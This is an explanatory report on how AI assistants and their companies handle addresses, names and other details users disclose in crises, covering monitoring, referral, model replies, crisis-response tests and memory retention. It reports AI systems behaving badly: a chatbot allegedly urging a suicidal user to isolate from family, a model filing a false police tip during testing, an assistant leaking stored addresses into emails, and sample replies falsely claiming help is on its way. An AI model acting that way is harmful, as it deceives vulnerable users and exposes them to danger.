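# How AI assistants should handle personal details that users disclose in a crisis

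## What people disclose in a crisis and where the information goes

AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are chatbots built on large language models, which are programs that write a reply to whatever a user types. People use them for help with homework and computer code, and also talk to them about illness, fear, violence at home and thoughts of suicide. Some users volunteer personal details, such as an address, a diagnosis or the name of someone they are afraid of. A crisis disclosure is a personal detail that a user volunteers while in apparent danger or distress. It can help somebody reach the user in time, but it can also send police to the wrong door or help a violent partner find the user, so the companies that run assistants have to decide who may see it and for what reason.

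People in a crisis sometimes tell a chatbot what they tell nobody else. A 29-year-old woman confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT before her death but kept them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). A friend who hears this can call someone, but a chatbot can pass the information on only if the company behind it has built a way to do that, as some companies now have.

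### Three invented cases

The right handling depends a good deal on who is in danger and from whom. Take three users, all invented:

- Case A: a user tells an assistant that they are thinking of suicide and gives their home address.
- Case B: a user names a person and writes that they will shoot them.
- Case C: a user hiding from a violent partner gives their new address, on a device that the partner may see.

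Clinicians would recognise all three situations. Shah, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs in Response to High-Risk Mental Health*, had four licensed therapists write statements that a client in an emergency might make. The statements covered threats to oneself or others, domestic violence, psychotic symptoms, inappropriate behaviour towards children and dangerous neglect of dependent adults. The therapists chose statements serious enough that a therapist would have to stop and assess whether to report the matter or intervene. In one, a client says her partner will kill her if she leaves. She describes a danger but gives no name or place. Cases A, B and C each add the missing detail that would let someone outside the conversation act.

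### Whose detail it is, and whether it is true

The address in case A looks like the user's own business, but anyone who shares the home is a bystander with the same address. The name in case B belongs to the threatened person, who may never have used the assistant and does not know about the conversation. That person has the most to gain if the information is passed on, and the user probably has the most to lose. The address in case C concerns the user and, if it is a refuge, every other resident, and their safety depends on it not being passed on. Case C also involves the violent partner, who is accused of a crime and has no chance to reply.

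A company may be able to check that an address exists or compare it with billing details on the account, but it is much harder to tell whether the user means what they wrote. Therapists can draw on a client's manner, history and answers to screening questions, as Shah and colleagues point out, while a company has text and account data. Users may be joking, venting or writing fiction, and someone else may be typing on their unlocked phone. A person can also put a stranger's address in a false suicide message to get police sent there. In case C, the person asking an assistant about the new address could be the partner, posing as the user.

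How certain a system should be that a user is at risk depends on what it will do in response. Anthropic runs a classifier, a small AI model that sorts text into categories, over conversations on its Claude website. When the classifier detects possible suicidal thoughts, or a fictional scenario about suicide or self-harm, the site shows a banner that points to helplines. Showing the banner to a novelist by mistake wastes a second or two of their time, but sending armed police to their door would do more harm, so evidence that justifies a banner may fall well short of justifying a call to the police.

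### The path of a disclosure

*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) sets out five stages for reports to police: conversation, detection, review, referral and subsequent use. A crisis disclosure can pass through the same stages in all three cases if referral also includes notices to relatives and other contacts.

Once a user types a detail into the conversation, the company holds it in its log, the stored record of the conversation and the account, in order to produce a reply. Some assistants also have a memory, which carries information from one conversation into later ones. The chat history on the user's own device may hold another copy. That copy may be the dangerous one for the user in case C, because a partner who picks up the tablet can scroll back to the address without any decision by the company.

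Next, automated systems scan what the user wrote for signs of risk. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (a way of spotting copies of known files), alongside reports from users. The software can flag a conversation as risky before anyone has read it. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that, for a time, OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material but did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm. The systems OpenAI now describes look mainly for users who may hurt themselves or others. The user in case C is doing neither, so that disclosure may well go no further than the log and the device.

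A flag can lead to human review. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that trained staff read the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour. They then decide whether to dismiss the case, pass it on for closer investigation or act against the account. In case A, a reviewer may be the first person other than the user to see the address beside the suicidal thoughts. How quickly that happens is uncertain. OpenAI says it tries to review possible suicide alerts in under an hour, but Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages.

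After review, the company may send an alert to a parent, a chosen contact or a crisis service, or make a referral to police or another authority that had not asked for the information. For case A, the relevant OpenAI feature is Trusted Contact, which lets an adult user nominate another adult, who must accept the role beforehand. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT first tells the user that the contact may be notified and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. If reviewers then find a serious concern, OpenAI sends the contact a brief message that self-harm came up in a worrying way, without chat details.

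The user's address is therefore not passed on. A close friend probably knows it already, but a user who has nominated nobody is worse off. Cheon and colleagues record that in August 2025 OpenAI's stated practice was not to refer self-harm cases to police. Under that practice, the address a rescuer would need to find the user could stay in the log and reach nobody, unless the user took the assistant's advice and called for help.

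OpenAI says it notifies police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It may give them all or part of the conversation, along with account information. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended an account over talk of gun violence but did not notify police. The account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, the following February.

The company has less control over later use than over any other stage. Police who received the conversation in case B to prevent a shooting can hand it to prosecutors, who would use it to seek punishment. A friend who receives an alert about the user in case A might visit, call an ambulance or tell the whole family.

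### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps explain why these steps feel so different from one another. According to the theory, people always share information in some setting, and each setting has norms about where the information may go. A flow of information respects privacy when it follows those norms. Two doctors can therefore discuss a patient's diagnosis without breaching privacy, but telling the patient's employer can be a breach.

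Five elements describe a flow. They are the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person whom the information is about), the type of information, and the condition of transfer, such as consent, confidentiality or a legal requirement. If one element changes, the result is a different flow and somebody has to justify it afresh. In case A the elements would change like this, with a report to police included for comparison:

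| Element | User writes to the assistant | Reviewer reads the chat | Chosen contact gets an alert | Police get a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The user | The company | The company | The company |
| Recipient | The model and the company that runs it | Trained staff | A friend or relative | Police |
| Subject | The user, and anyone who shares the home | The same people | The user | The user, and anyone who shares the home |
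| Type of information | Suicidal thoughts and an address | The flagged conversation and its surroundings | The bare fact that self-harm came up | Some or all of the conversation, account information, perhaps the address |
| Condition of transfer | To get a reply | To judge how serious the risk is | The user chose this contact in advance | The company's own judgment, within the law |

The alert arguably best respects the original setting, since the user picked the recipient and the company removes almost all the details. The report to police changes the recipient and the condition of transfer, and includes far more information. That doesn't make the report wrong, but a user's willingness to tell a chatbot something is no evidence of willingness to tell the police. In Case C, the flow becomes dangerous just because a different person reads the same address on the same screen.

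The theory is hard to apply here because it requires an existing norm to measure against, and conversations with AI are too new to have settled ones. They resemble counselling in what people confide, but a provider stores them, as with email, and a company monitors them, as with social media. Cheon and colleagues therefore start from a protective default, under which a company uses conversations only to produce replies and must justify any other use. They acknowledge that this default is a moral choice and not a norm observed among users.

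One objection is that it misreads some users. A person who types a home address into a message about suicide may be asking for somebody to come. Another may have typed it only because the assistant needed a location to find a local helpline. Both could use the same words, and the company cannot use the five elements to determine which response the user expected. It can use them to identify what it would have to find out, and the simplest way to find out is for the assistant to ask.

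### What the model decides and what the company decides

An assistant's reply to a message is separate from the company's response to it. Training and the company's standing instructions shape the reply before the user arrives. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse instructions that could meaningfully enable violence, to calm a user in distress and to point towards crisis services. Within those limits, the model determines the wording, including whether to ask a question, offer a helpline or repeat the address back. In the process described above, it does not set the threshold for human review, choose the reviewers or call the police. People at the company write the rules for these steps, and staff apply them to whatever the automated systems have flagged.

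A model and the systems that monitor its conversations may treat the same message differently. The model may take the threat in case B for screenplay dialogue and carry on, while a classifier flags it. Or the model may answer the user in case A with great care, but no system flags the message, so nobody at the company learns of it. An assistant that tells a frightened user the conversation will stay between them is promising something it cannot ensure.

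Trusted Contact makes the distinction between the assistant's replies and the company's monitoring and review slightly less clear, because ChatGPT warns the user in the chat that a notice may go out, but monitoring software triggers the warning. The company is responsible for both. The distinction matters mostly for choosing a fix, which could be better training if a reply gives away an address or more reviewers if the review team is understaffed.

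### How common these conversations are

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) provides the main published figures. The company estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking. It also estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some users fall into more than one group, so the percentages cannot be added together.

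Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that the 0.15% came to about 1.2 million people a week, based on more than 800 million weekly users. By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work*. The company appears not to have published a newer share since October 2025. If the share was still 0.15% in February, it would have come to about 1.35 million people a week.

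The 0.15% figure is rough. OpenAI warns that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the result a lot, and that catching a useful share of them means accepting some false positives. If the software wrongly counted one ordinary user in 3,000, those errors alone would account for more than a fifth of the 0.15%. The weekly figure also doesn't show how many different people are involved over a year, since some of the same users presumably return. Platformer cites an estimate that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. Thoughts over a year are a much broader measure than planning within a week, but against that background OpenAI's estimate is not surprising.

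Figures from other companies are harder to use. Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, narrowed them to roughly 639,000 by filtering for unique users, and looked for people seeking personal guidance, a category much broader than crises.

The available figures for threats like the one in case B count outcomes but not conversations. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no baseline for those referrals, so we don't know how many users threaten somebody else or how many of those threats reviewers read. The referrals can't be measured against the 1.35 million figure, which concerns suicide, because OpenAI mostly handles suicide risk without going to the police. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to Constantin (2026) in *ChatGPT teen safety*, and that report could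 supply the missing figures. None of these counts has a separate category for users who are in danger from somebody else, like the user in case C.

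## How the model should answer

The model replies within seconds, before anyone at the company has read the message, and many users never get any other response. The reply should guide the user towards help and send personal details only where that help requires them. This depends on several small choices about wording and which tools to use.

### Asking for a location

OpenAI says ChatGPT shows local crisis resources and, in the most serious cases, directs people to emergency help. The model needs the user's country to find a national helpline, because the number works only there, and it may need the city to find a walk-in clinic or a refuge. It doesn't need the street address, which is necessary only for someone going to the user's door.

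The model should therefore ask for only as precise a location as it needs and explain why it is asking, because a frightened person could take "Where are you?" as an attempt to trace them. It shouldn't wait for an answer before giving the number to call. If the product supplies an approximate location, the model can give the likely number at once and ask the user to correct it if they are somewhere else, as travellers and people using a virtual private network sometimes will be.

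An emergency operator needs much more detail than the model does, such as the street, the floor, the door code and whether there is a weapon in the room. The model can help the user prepare these details without asking for them. For example, it can say, "Give them your address first, in case the call drops," so that the user tells the operator the address without entering it in the company's log.

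### Repeating the detail and putting it into tools

It is usually enough for the model to say "the address you gave me" instead of repeating the address. Emergency operators read an address back to catch mistakes before they send a crew, so a user may well conclude that somebody is coming if a chatbot does the same, even though the chatbot sends nobody. The company already has the address in its log, so repeating it gives the company no new information. But it puts another copy on the screen, and a voice assistant would read it out to anyone in the room.

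The model should make an exception when the user wants text that needs the detail, such as a message asking a friend to come over, because someone in distress shouldn't have to fill in blanks.

Web search raises a separate problem because the query may go to another company. Under contextual integrity, this is a new flow of information to a new recipient. A search for suicide helplines in Ireland finds the same number without the user's street or confession, so the model should leave both out of the query. It should also leave unnecessary details out of map searches, online forms and emails.

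The model should refuse to run some searches. In *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI explains that it trains ChatGPT to interpret ordinary-looking requests in light of earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. For example, the model should not look up a shop's closing time for a user who has threatened someone who works there.

### Telling the user to share less

Privacy advice is usually sensible, but it is badly timed in case A. The user has just disclosed suicidal thoughts, perhaps for the first time, and a warning about personal information could sound like a scolding. The user may also need to give the same address to an ambulance service a minute later. Any privacy advice worth giving can wait until the danger has passed.

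In case B the advice would be harmful, because telling the user to leave names out would coach them to avoid detection. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarise its principles for teenage users, which direct the assistant to refuse to help conceal harm, and it is hard to see why an adult's threat to shoot someone should be treated differently. Case C is the one where the model should give the advice early, because the violent partner doesn't have the address.

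### Good and bad replies to the three cases

A bad reply to case A would be: "I've noted your address and help is on its way. For your safety, please avoid sharing personal information online." The first sentence is false and could stop the user from calling anyone, and the second sounds like a scolding. A better reply might be: "I'm glad you told me. I can't send anyone to you. If you might act on this soon, please call emergency services now and give them the address you gave me. Are you alone, and is there anything near you that you could use to hurt yourself?" If the user seems safe for the moment, the model can ask whether they gave the address because they want somebody to come. If they say yes, that is a reason to help them make the call.

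In case B, the model can fail by taking the user's side, agreeing that the named person deserves it and helping work out where that person will be. It can also fail by replying "I can't help with that" and ending the conversation with someone who may be holding a gun. A better reply takes the threat seriously and asks about the immediate danger: "You've told me you're going to shoot him. Are you near him now, and do you have the gun with you?" It then asks the user to move away from the weapon, suggests someone they could call, and gives a crisis line.

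*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who are frightened by their own violent thoughts may have anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Someone in that position needs reassurance and treatment, and an accusation could do them real harm.

In case B, the model should ask questions only to calm the situation. More detail about the target and timing would help a reviewer, but a model that draws it out while posing as a sympathetic listener is secretly investigating the user. OpenAI says its criteria for notifying police can be met even if the user never states the target, means and timing, so the model doesn't need to press for these details.

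A bad reply to case C thanks the user for the new address, repeats it, uses it to search a map for the nearest police station and offers to remember it. A good reply might begin, "You don't need to tell me where you are. Could your partner open this device or get into this account?" If the user says yes, the assistant should keep its reply short and suggest contacting a domestic violence service from a phone the partner has never been able to use. If the partner is outside the door, the assistant should give the emergency number first.

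If someone later types "What was my new address again?" into the same chat, the model can't tell whether the user or their partner is asking. The user almost certainly knows where they live, so declining to repeat the address is at most a small inconvenience to them. A partner can still scroll up to find it, but withholding it helps if the conversation is long or the assistant is speaking aloud. Saved memories make the problem harder because the question can then come weeks later in a different chat.

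### Promises the model cannot keep

If a user asks whether the conversation will stay private, "yes" would be untrue for ChatGPT, because of human review and possible referrals. "The police already have this" would probably be untrue as well, since the model normally can't tell from the chat what the monitoring systems have done. An accurate answer would be "I can't contact anyone myself, but the company stores chats, and its staff may read some of them for safety reasons."

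Someone who learns that strangers could read the chat may stop typing, even if, like the woman in NPR's report, they have told nobody except ChatGPT. But a false promise of secrecy gets people to talk by deceiving them, and it harms those whose words later reach a relative or a police officer. It would also stop working once a few such cases became public. The model must tell the truth when a user asks about privacy or is plainly relying on secrecy, but it doesn't need to open with a warning.

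A false claim to have called for help is more dangerous. In case A, the user might unlock the front door and wait for an ambulance that nobody has called. In case B, a bluff about the police might frighten the user into stopping, but it might also make them act sooner. Either way, the threatened person gets no warning. People who are losing touch with reality can't easily check such a claim. In an amended complaint against OpenAI, published by Tech Justice Law (2025), a 48-year-old man in Ontario with no previous diagnosis alleges that ChatGPT brought on a mental health crisis.

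One of the lawsuits of November 2025 makes a more direct allegation about secrecy and isolation. The parents of a recent graduate who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT deepened his despair. The Express Tribune reports that CNN reviewed roughly 70 pages of his final conversation and thousands of earlier messages, in which the chatbot reportedly affirmed his suicidal thoughts and urged him to cut off contact with his family. According to Tech Justice Law, which represents the parents, they are the first plaintiffs to accuse OpenAI and its chief executive of manslaughter over ChatGPT. No court has yet tested these allegations. If they are accurate, the model steered him away from the people who could have come to the house. A model that promises "this stays between us" also steers a user away from such people, though more gently.

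### What the companies' own documents ask for

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The Spec ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nothing in a conversation can override them. System instructions come next, followed by those of the developer who built the product, then the user's, and finally guidelines.

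The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec already had rules headed "Protect people's privacy" and "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm", as thezvi records in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. These aims conflict less often than one might expect. In case B, refusing to look up the named person serves both, and so does leaving the address out of a search in case C. In case A, the model can point to emergency services without passing the address to anyone. The aims conflict when someone other than the user would have to receive the information, and that decision belongs mostly to the company.

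OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since. According to OpenAI, the October 2025 update extended the self-harm section to cover delusions and mania, and added a section discouraging language likely to isolate users from other people. The December update covered teenagers. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* explains that the assistant should urge them to contact emergency services or crisis resources when the risk is imminent. In August 2026 OpenAI added the section "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Judging by its title, a model that claims to have sent an ambulance breaks this rule.

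The principles relevant to contacting third parties come from rules that OpenAI wrote in September 2025 for agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending email. An agent may act only within a scope that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. It should also minimize irreversible actions and disclose them. Emailing the police when the user never asked for it is hard to reconcile with either principle.

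Under Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Claude should direct users to emergency services or basic safety guidance when there is a risk to human life, according to ChatAI's *Anthropic Updates Claude's Constitution With New Detail on Safety, Ethics, and Helpfulness*. Claude also must not deceive anyone into thinking they are talking with a person, a rule thezvi quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. This matters in a crisis because a user who believes a human counsellor is reading may expect the counsellor to send help.

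### What tests of crisis replies have measured

Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent comparison of how models reply to people in crisis, reported in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. They had a language model play six invented people, from teenagers to an elderly widow, each at two stages, thinking about suicide and planning it. The simulated users held 960 conversations of 20 turns with two companion apps, which offer friendship or romance, and four general assistants. Another model, GPT-5.4, checked every reply for nine harmful behaviours and seven protective ones.

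Character.AI's three characters showed five or more instances of harmful behaviour in 85% to 92.5% of conversations. The rate was 82.5% for Grok 4.3, 76.7% for Replika, 35.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16.7% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of conversations, so recognising the danger did not guarantee a safe reply. Once users were planning suicide, GPT-5.5's rate fell from 23.3% to 10%, while Grok's rose from 65% to 100%.

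The judge came from the same company as GPT-5.5, which may have helped that model. The six human experts checked the definitions of the behaviours but not the judge's marks on the transcripts. A biased judge could plausibly change the order of the two best models, but it is unlikely to explain a gap between 10% and 92.5%.

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues sent each of 2,046 single messages from public mental health datasets to five models three times, and used GPT-4o mini to score the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). Overall, between 0.26% and 2.79% of replies got the lowest score. For messages about self-harm, the figure was 1.2% for GPT-5 nano and 17.5% for Grok 4 Fast. GPT-4o mini was also one of the five models tested, but its own replies got the lowest average score, so the scoring doesn't seem to have been biased in its favour. Only 21 of the messages contained violent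 thoughts, far too few to show how these models would handle case B.

To count as fully appropriate, a reply to suicidal thoughts had to offer resources suited to the user's location. But the models saw only one message, with no earlier conversation and no follow-up. A model that asked which country the user was in would never get an answer, so the test probably favoured models that guessed the location.

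In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 therapists and trainees played fictional clients who revealed one more risk factor in each message, such as a past suicide attempt or a feeling of hopelessness. They, rather than an automated judge, annotated 829 replies from a single open-source model, OLMo-2-32b. The model nearly always expressed empathy, but it named a specific resource only 41% of the time and invited the user to keep talking only 14% of the time. By the seventh message, it was about 16% as likely to invite the user to continue as it was at the start. The rates may not hold for other models, but the finding is a good reason to be wary of privacy warnings in mid-crisis, which users could take as another sign that the model is closing the conversation.

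Shah and colleagues checked 180 replies from six models for the same five behaviours. Their test statements, written by therapists, come closest to cases B and C. Claude 3.7 named the danger explicitly every time, while ChatGPT, Grok and Llama did so less than half the time.

All four tests measure the quality of support. None of them scores what the model did with a personal detail:

| Test | Who wrote the messages | Who scored the replies | Closest it comes to personal details |
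|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | A model playing six people | GPT-5.4 | Whether the reply gave safety resources |
| Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues | Public datasets | GPT-4o mini | Whether the resources suited the user's location |
| Judd and colleagues | Therapists playing clients | The same therapists | Whether the reply named a specific resource |
| Shah and colleagues | Four licensed therapists | Mental health experts | Whether the reply named a specific resource |

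A model could get full marks on any of them and still print the address in case C or paste it into a search. An easy way to test for this would be to plant an invented address in the conversation and check whether it turns up in the reply, a search query or a draft email. It would be best to run the test on the finished product, as Liao and colleagues did. OpenAI has moved sensitive conversations from some models to safer ones, so testing a model directly may not show what ChatGPT users see.

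### Should a model with tools contact the authorities itself?

Some assistants can now browse the web, fill in forms and send email, so a model could in principle report case B to the police within seconds. That speed could matter because a threatened person may not have time to wait for human review.

The objections are stronger, at least for now. A model can't verify a threat any better than the company can, so a hoaxer could easily use it to send police to a stranger's door. Scale makes this worse, because if ChatGPT called emergency services in one in a hundred of the conversations behind the estimate of 1.35 million users a week, it would make about 13,500 calls a week. A report directly from the model would also skip the only stage at which a person can notice that the "threat" is dialogue from a screenplay. In case C, a well-meant message to the wrong relative could reveal the address.

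A model can also contact the police when there is no emergency. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website on July 18, 2026, after Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on random webpages. This happened by accident during a test, with no user in crisis, and police found that the tip had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

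The model can still help a user to contact someone. If the user in case A asks the model to message their sister, the model should draft the message, show it to the user and send it once they agree. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) describes a version of this, with one-click messages to saved contacts and suggested wording for people who don't know how to begin.

The hardest situation is a user who writes that they have taken an overdose and then stops replying. They can no longer consent to anything, and waiting for consent could kill them. The best answer is probably to get consent in advance. OpenAI was considering letting users opt in to having ChatGPT reach out to a chosen contact in severe cases. It later released Trusted Contact, which is slower because staff review the conversation first, but the review gives them a chance to catch a mistake. If the user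 hasn't nominated anyone, the model can only keep the emergency number on the screen and keep asking for a reply, while the company decides whether to send help.

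## What the assistant remembers later

Suppose the user in case A gets through the night and comes back a week later for help with a job letter. Whether the user's earlier disclosure of suicidal thoughts affects that letter depends on the assistant's memory. A language model doesn't by itself keep anything between conversations, so the company has to store information and add it to the model's input when a new chat begins. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which software extracts short statements from past chats, such as "the user is vegetarian", and puts them into the instructions the model receives before the user's first message.

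### How memory works in the main assistants

ChatGPT can use saved memories, which are separate notes it writes when the user asks or when a detail looks useful. It can also draw on past chats even if it saved no note. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a newer version that keeps updating one broad summary instead of a list. On some plans, ChatGPT also draws on connected apps such as Gmail, so an email from a refuge could supply an address that the user never typed.

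Claude saves notes by topic during a chat. On paid plans it can also search old chats when the user asks, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Its memory is on by default for individual users. Gemini keeps notes that users enter in the settings or ask it to save, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. It also learns from past chats, and Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence* reports that this stays on by default even for people who decline Google's wider personalisation feature.

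ChatGPT and Claude both let users group chats on one subject into projects. ChatGPT's project-only setting stops information from passing in either direction between a project and the chats outside it. In Claude, notes from a project can turn up in outside chats unless the user changes a setting, so someone who keeps a project for therapy exercises could wrongly assume that its contents stay there.

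All three assistants offer temporary chats that add nothing to memory. The companies still keep these chats for a limited time, which is up to 72 hours for Gemini, according to Android Authority, and 30 days by default for Claude, according to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*. Temporary chats are poorly suited to a crisis because users have to choose them at the start, and someone who opens a chat about insomnia may not know that they will later write about suicide.

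### What the companies tell users about sensitive details

Anthropic has the strictest default of the three. Claude does not store sensitive details, such as those about health, religion or politics, unless the user opts in, and it then shows a notice each time it saves one. It never saves criminal history, immigration status or government ID numbers. Suicidal thoughts presumably count as health information, so the default should keep them out of memory in case A.

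An address, however, isn't among the sensitive topics that Anthropic names, although the list is open-ended, and the things Claude does remember include "the people and places in your work and life". The default that protects the user in case A may therefore not protect the user in case C. The notices could also interrupt a conversation about suicide with a question about settings, because Claude offers to turn the setting on the first time it declines to save something sensitive.

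OpenAI warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if users share it, and suggests a temporary chat without personalisation. That leaves the decision to users, who may not see the risk. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 American adults who used general chatbots for mental health support. The interviewees tended to think emotional disclosures needed less protection than financial or location data, and some thought the law protected their chats as it does therapy sessions. 21 interviews are too few to establish how common these beliefs are, but people who hold them are unlikely to look for a temporary chat.

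Google's published rule is more about using sensitive data than storing it. Google says in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that Gemini aims to avoid making proactive assumptions about sensitive data such as health, but will discuss the data if the user asks.

### What deleting a chat leaves behind

Deleting a chat is often not enough to remove a personal detail from an assistant's memory. OpenAI says a saved memory can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from. To remove a detail from ChatGPT, the user has to delete both, then check the summary, any files and any connected apps. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option makes the detail come up less often but leaves the source in place. In Gemini, users can delete saved notes in the settings and separately delete the activity record Gemini uses to learn about them.

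Claude's notes also remain after the user deletes the chat. Before rebuilding the feature, Anthropic removed deleted conversations from the memory summary, usually within a day.

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested what five products remembered in June and July 2026. They invented two people with about 83 personal details each, including health problems and self-harm, and worked the details into ordinary chats on free accounts without asking the assistant to remember anything. Then they deleted the chats but not the saved memory, and looked for each detail on the memory page that users can open and by asking the assistant. ChatGPT had kept 80.7% of the details, but its memory page showed only 39.8%. Claude had kept 31.3%, and its memory page showed 25.3%.

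Words such as "remember" in pasted text led Claude to store more identifiers. It stored none from the ordinary chats, but it stored half of those in pasted text with such words, including phone numbers and legal names. A farewell letter is likely to contain the word "remember".

The researchers next deleted everything, waited 48 hours and asked again. ChatGPT still gave the right detail in 26.7% of its answers to direct questions, Copilot in 23.8%, Replika in 13.4%, Claude in 0.6% and Gemini in none. Replika's leaks included details about self-harm. Part of ChatGPT's figure could reflect slow deletion, because OpenAI says deletion takes time to spread and may take up to 30 days for some of this information. Even a temporary delay could expose the user in case C if the partner picks up the tablet on the second day.

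### How a memory does harm

In case A, the model might write in the job letter that the applicant is "returning to work after a difficult period with my mental health". A user in a hurry could send the letter as written, and an employer would learn something the user had disclosed to get help. Or the model might leave the detail out of the letter but steer the user towards less demanding jobs without telling them why.

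In case C, the partner could learn roughly where the refuge is without asking for the address. OpenAI gives restaurant searches as an example of how memory helps, since remembering the user's location makes the results more useful. If the partner opens the account and asks where to eat tonight, the assistant could list places near the refuge. A link below the answer may also lead to the chat in which the user gave the address.

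An assistant that can send email can also leak stored details that way. Jarin and colleagues tried to get Gemini to put stored details into emails to an outsider, and it did so in 31.9% of attempts. The details it sent included the home address. They used prompts meant to provoke a leak, so the rate in ordinary use is presumably lower.

If the threat in case B was dialogue for a screenplay, remembering it can harm the user, because every later chat would start from a note that this person has talked about shooting someone.

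### The case for remembering

Forgetting is dangerous too. The user in case A might open a new chat three days later and ask about the maximum dose of a common painkiller. The user in case B might make the threat in one chat and ask in another when the shop closes. Both questions look ordinary unless the model has the earlier conversation. OpenAI said in April 2026 that some risks become clear only from a pattern across conversations.

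A person who has described a suicide attempt once may be unable to face describing it again. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* offers the opt-in setting to people who are tired of re-explaining such topics. Its example is a gluten allergy, but the argument is much stronger for something that was painful to say the first time.

An assistant that remembers a user's crisis should probably let the user raise the subject, and then not make them explain everything again. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a study that built simulated crises on chat histories donated by volunteers, warns that users may not want an assistant to return to an experience they have chosen to leave alone. Bringing it up could also make them rely more on AI for support.

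An old disclosure also shouldn't count as a new emergency. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), which examines conversations with a mental health AI, has a sensible rule for judging flags. Past suicidal thoughts can help to interpret what the user says today, but there must be evidence in the current session to justify the flag. Without such a rule, an assistant could keep treating someone as at risk for years after a single crisis.

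### OpenAI's safety summaries

OpenAI keeps crisis information separate from ChatGPT's ordinary memory. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A separate model trained for safety reasoning writes them. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time but has not said how long. For now, they cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

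In OpenAI's own tests across several conversations, the update raised GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. If 39% is a relative gain, safe responses could have risen from 40 in 100 to about 56, or from 60 to about 83, which would leave about 44 or 17 unsafe responses in 100.

OpenAI also scored the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is worrying because a summary that recorded a novelist's scene as a confession would make the model respond with unnecessary caution, and the novelist might never find out about the mistake.

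The summaries carry information from one conversation into later ones, so a user could reasonably call them memory, although OpenAI says they are not meant as long-term memory. Turning memory off doesn't stop this use of earlier context, and OpenAI says it may also use limited safety context in temporary chats. This is reasonable, because a person planning violence could otherwise opt out with one click. But someone who has turned memory off probably believes the assistant starts afresh each time.

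### Do models use remembered facts only where they fit?

Researchers have mostly used invented people to test how assistants handle remembered details. For *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) created ten people, with an average of 147 facts each, and put the facts into the tested model's memory. The model then had to write roughly 46 messages on each person's behalf to recipients such as a landlord, a bank or a crisis counsellor. GPT-5, playing three people with different attitudes to privacy, labelled each fact as necessary or inappropriate for each message. The researchers scored only the labels on which all three agreed.

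Each model answered every request five times, and a fact counted as a violation if the model revealed it even once in a message where it didn't belong. GPT-5 did this with 25.1% of the facts, Claude Sonnet 4 with 44.4% and Qwen-3 32B with 69.1%. GPT-4o had the lowest rate, 14.8%, but it also included only 44% of the facts that its messages needed, compared with 56.6% for GPT-5.

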